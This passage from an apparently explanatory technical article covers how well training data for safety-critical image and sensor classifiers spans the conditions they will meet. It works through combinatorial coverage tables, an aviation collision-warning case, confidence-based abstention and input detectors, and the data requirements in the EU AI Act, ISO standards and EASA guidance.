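where $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of values of *t* factors, and $D^t$ is the set of those that appear in the data.

Suppose the crossing has four factors:

- *light:* day, dusk or night
- *weather:* clear, rain, fog or snow
- *sensor:* working, dirty lens, or a loose cable that blanks out parts of the picture
- *clutter:* quiet or busy background

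There are 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 full combinations. The six pairings of factors give 12 + 9 + 6 + 12 + 8 + 6 = 53 pairs. Suppose the developer recorded everything except sensor faults in bad weather, because the technicians tested dirty lenses and loose cables only on fine days.

| Factors considered together | Possible combinations | Present in the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
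| 2 | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| 3 | 102 | 72 | 71% |
| 4 | 72 | 36 | 50% |

Every individual condition is present, so a checklist of conditions would not reveal the gaps. The six missing pairs combine each of the two faults with each of the three kinds of bad weather. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the coverage figure of 89%, which sounds reassuring even though half of all full combinations contain one of these pairs.

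Filling such gaps can be cheap. Twelve well-chosen recording sessions are enough for all 53 pairs:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Working, busy | Dirty lens, quiet | Loose cable, quiet |
| Rain | Dirty lens, quiet | Loose cable, busy | Working, quiet |
| Fog | Loose cable, quiet | Working, quiet | Dirty lens, busy |
| Snow | Working, busy | Dirty lens, quiet | Loose cable, quiet |

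These sessions contain only 12 of the 72 full combinations, and they confound some factors. For example, the only busy foggy scene is also at night with a dirty lens. A developer who can run more sessions should use them to separate these factors.

#### Comparing the training data with use

Critics of combinatorial coverage objected that most possible combinations never occur naturally, so a data set could score badly for lacking things that nobody will meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that compares two data sets with each other instead. If *S* is the training data and *T* the data from use, it is

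$$\text{SDCC}^t = \frac{|D_T^t \setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|},$$

the share of the combinations met in use that the training data lacks. A value of 0 means that nothing is missing. At the crossing the value for pairs is 6/53, or 11%, if every pair occurs in use. If the crossing is in a place without snow, only 45 pairs occur and 4 are missing, which gives 9%. Extra combinations in the training data do not affect the result.

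The evidence that better coverage gives better classifiers is fairly limited. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* reports that Lanus and colleagues found a better-performing model with greater coverage. The 2022 paper on combinatorial testing showed on handwritten digits that coverage can help choose training sets, difficult test sets and examples for retraining, but recognising digits is much easier than classifying images from a camera in sleet. The analogy with software is also imperfect, because a program that handles a combination correctly once will normally do so again, whereas a classifier can be right on one foggy picture and wrong on the next. A combination with a single example has therefore barely been tested.

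#### An aviation example

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) counted the combinations of flight conditions for a system that warns pilots of a collision. They divided the height difference between two aircraft into 100 intervals, the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations.

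They then removed the combinations that cannot lead to a collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends by at most 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of 533 feet in ten seconds. A separation of 100 feet counts as a near miss, so any altitude difference above 633 feet is safe with ten seconds to go. They also removed pairs of aircraft that are already moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations.

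Their database held 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. It had covered 6,455 before the removal, so about 69% of those didn't matter. Low coverage was to be expected, since nobody had designed the simulations for it, but it shows that a large data set can still miss most of the combinations that matter. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

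Stefani and colleagues say that the removal discards no combination that matters for safety. This is true only if the other aircraft flies level, as it does in their scenarios. If it can climb or descend too, larger gaps can close in the same time. They also point out that covering a combination means only that somebody has tried it, not that the system handled it correctly.

Another limit is that coverage counts only the factors on the list. If nobody listed condensation inside the camera housing, the data can reach 100% coverage without a single example of it.

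### Keeping conditions out for testing

Some conditions should be kept out of the training set for testing. The twelve sessions above leave 60 combinations that the developer can record for this purpose. If the classifier learned conditions in pairs and then handles a busy snowy night with a dirty lens, that is some evidence that it combines them correctly. At least one held-out condition should be unlike anything in training by the network's measure of similarity, not just to the eye. Once a developer has tuned the system on a held-out condition, performance on that condition is no longer evidence of how the system will handle unknown ones.

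Each tested condition needs enough pictures to estimate its error rate. If a classifier errs on 10% of 100 pictures, the uncertainty is about 6 percentage points either way; with 1,000 pictures, it is about 2. If it makes no errors in 100 pictures, its true error rate could still be 3%. These figures assume independent pictures. EASA wants no data point to appear in both the training and the test set of a safety-related system. But at ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split can meet that requirement and still put near-copies of training pictures in the test set. Splitting by recording session avoids this.

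EASA separates two qualities of a data set. Completeness means that every part of the operational design domain contains examples. Developers can check this by dividing the domain into small boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the points in each. Representativeness means that the proportions match those in use, which developers can check with standard statistical tests. One set of examples can rarely have both qualities. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of clear pictures and 40% of foggy ones, and fog makes up 3% of use. Its error rate would be 21% on a test set that is half fog, but 3.1% in use. The simplest solution is to measure the error for each condition separately and weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

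The validation data used to choose between classifiers should resemble the expected use in both the kinds and the amount of degradation. In time-series experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the best classifier sometimes depended on whether gaps of the same total length were scattered or continuous.

### Labels that the input no longer supports

Heavy degradation makes labels doubtful. If seven of ten people see a person on the track in a foggy picture, labeling it "person" overstates the certainty. The developer can use 0.7 as the training target, or leave the picture out of the training set and use it to test whether the system signals uncertainty.

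When degradation is simulated, the label comes from the clean original, so it remains certain even when the picture is completely black. Training on a few such pictures does no harm if the classes occur in realistic proportions, because the network learns to predict the frequency of each class, which is the best it can do. If the proportions are unrealistic, it learns the wrong frequencies.

Some inputs look normal but contain no useful information. If the crossing camera freezes, it can keep sending a sharp picture of an empty track while a lorry stands on the rails. A classifier that looks at one picture at a time can't learn to detect this from any training set, because the frozen picture is identical to a genuine one. A separate check on the sequence of pictures can detect it, since real pictures always vary slightly.

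### Refusing to answer

Under conditions its training set doesn't cover, a system needs a way to detect unreliable answers. The simplest is to refuse when the classifier's confidence is low. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of *c*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely class. Refusing is better when *p* is below 1 − *c*. If a refusal carries a fifth of the penalty of an error, the system should refuse when *p* is below 80%.

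In the two-sensor example, the rule with weights 4 and 1 can apply this threshold exactly, because its weighted sum determines the probability as long as the sensors behave as they did in training. (In the second row of the table, the software knows that A is missing and fills in 0.)

| Situation | Errors without refusals | Inputs refused | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors work | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
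| A is missing | 15.9% | 33.4% | 4.5% |
| A is noisy, unnoticed | 27.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% |
| A is stuck at +1, unnoticed | 49.9% | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Confidence is a poor guide in conditions that training left out. Refusal works well in the first two rows, where the rule's probabilities are right. In the last two, the sensor has changed but the rule still uses the old probabilities, so its confidence is wrong and it almost never refuses.

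Recent measurements on real networks are consistent with this. The confidence threshold that Dong and colleagues tested in 2026 kept 95% of the right answers but stopped only a third of the wrong ones. For a classifier that is 70% accurate, such a threshold would refuse 13 of every 100 inputs and raise accuracy on the rest to only 77%. No useful threshold exists for a model like the compressed one that Erol tested, which gave almost full confidence to right and wrong answers alike.

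A detector that examines the input has a better chance, because it doesn't depend on the classifier's output. It can check that readings vary, compare sensors with each other, or measure how far an input lies from the training data. According to EASA's paper, the last kind of detector should give a high probability to data from the training distribution and a low one to other data. The required figures depend on the use, so the developer has to choose and justify them.

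For each condition, developers should measure what share of bad inputs the detector catches and what share of good ones it refuses. When bad conditions are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as with Tesla's detector. A detector that learns to recognise fog would refuse foggy pictures that the classifier handles well. One that learns to predict the classifier's mistakes refuses fewer inputs for the same benefit, but it needs examples of those mistakes from every condition.

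A refusal is useful only if something sensible follows it. The system might take another picture, switch to a second model that works without the faulty sensor, or hand over to a person, if one is available and has enough time. The crossing can keep its barriers down, but a car at speed has no such easy fallback. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that an AI system at the limit of its domain may stop answering, or may invent an answer without telling the crew.

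The refused inputs should go back to the developer, because they show which conditions the original list left out. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) treats maintenance as part of a driving data set's life cycle, along with collection, annotation and curation.

### What laws and standards leave to the developer

Official texts differ in their legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Articles 10 (data) and 15 (accuracy and robustness) apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. An amending law postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. For cars and aircraft, the Act works indirectly, through the separate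 rules for those industries.

ISO 34503, *Road vehicles* (2023), is a voluntary standard for describing the conditions in which an automated vehicle should work. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), covers the safety of AI in mass-produced vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

EASA's concept paper is guidance and states that it is not yet definitive. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications, which it describes as a response to the AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had still not replied to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

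| Text | What the developer has to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; allow for the setting of use; identify gaps in the data | Which conditions count, and how much is "sufficiently" |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings; state its accuracy | Which faults to test, and what accuracy is enough |
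| ISO 34503 | Describe operating conditions in a fixed hierarchy and format | How to test the conditions, and how to monitor them in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive safety requirements, consider the quality and completeness of data, and assemble evidence for a safety argument | How to turn this into a data set for a particular function |
| EASA concept paper | Define parameters and ranges; check completeness and representativeness; detect input from outside the domain | The method, the size of the boxes and the number of points in each |

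The phrase "free of errors" in the European Commission's *Article 10* could mislead a developer into deleting noisy readings. If the readings in use are also noisy, this would remove examples the classifier needs and make the data less representative, which the same paragraph forbids. The sensible interpretation is that labels should be correct and measurements should be as imperfect as those in use.

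EASA's advice on cleaning data carries a similar risk. It mentions removing rows with missing values or filling the gaps, usually with the mean. Removing the rows means training the classifier only on complete data, which badly hurt XGBoost in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

Developers can find some help with the open questions in BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), which works through an object detector example but does not address every requirement. In aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but gives no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for reaching them. EASA's own paper says that checking completeness takes extensive expert judgement, case by case.
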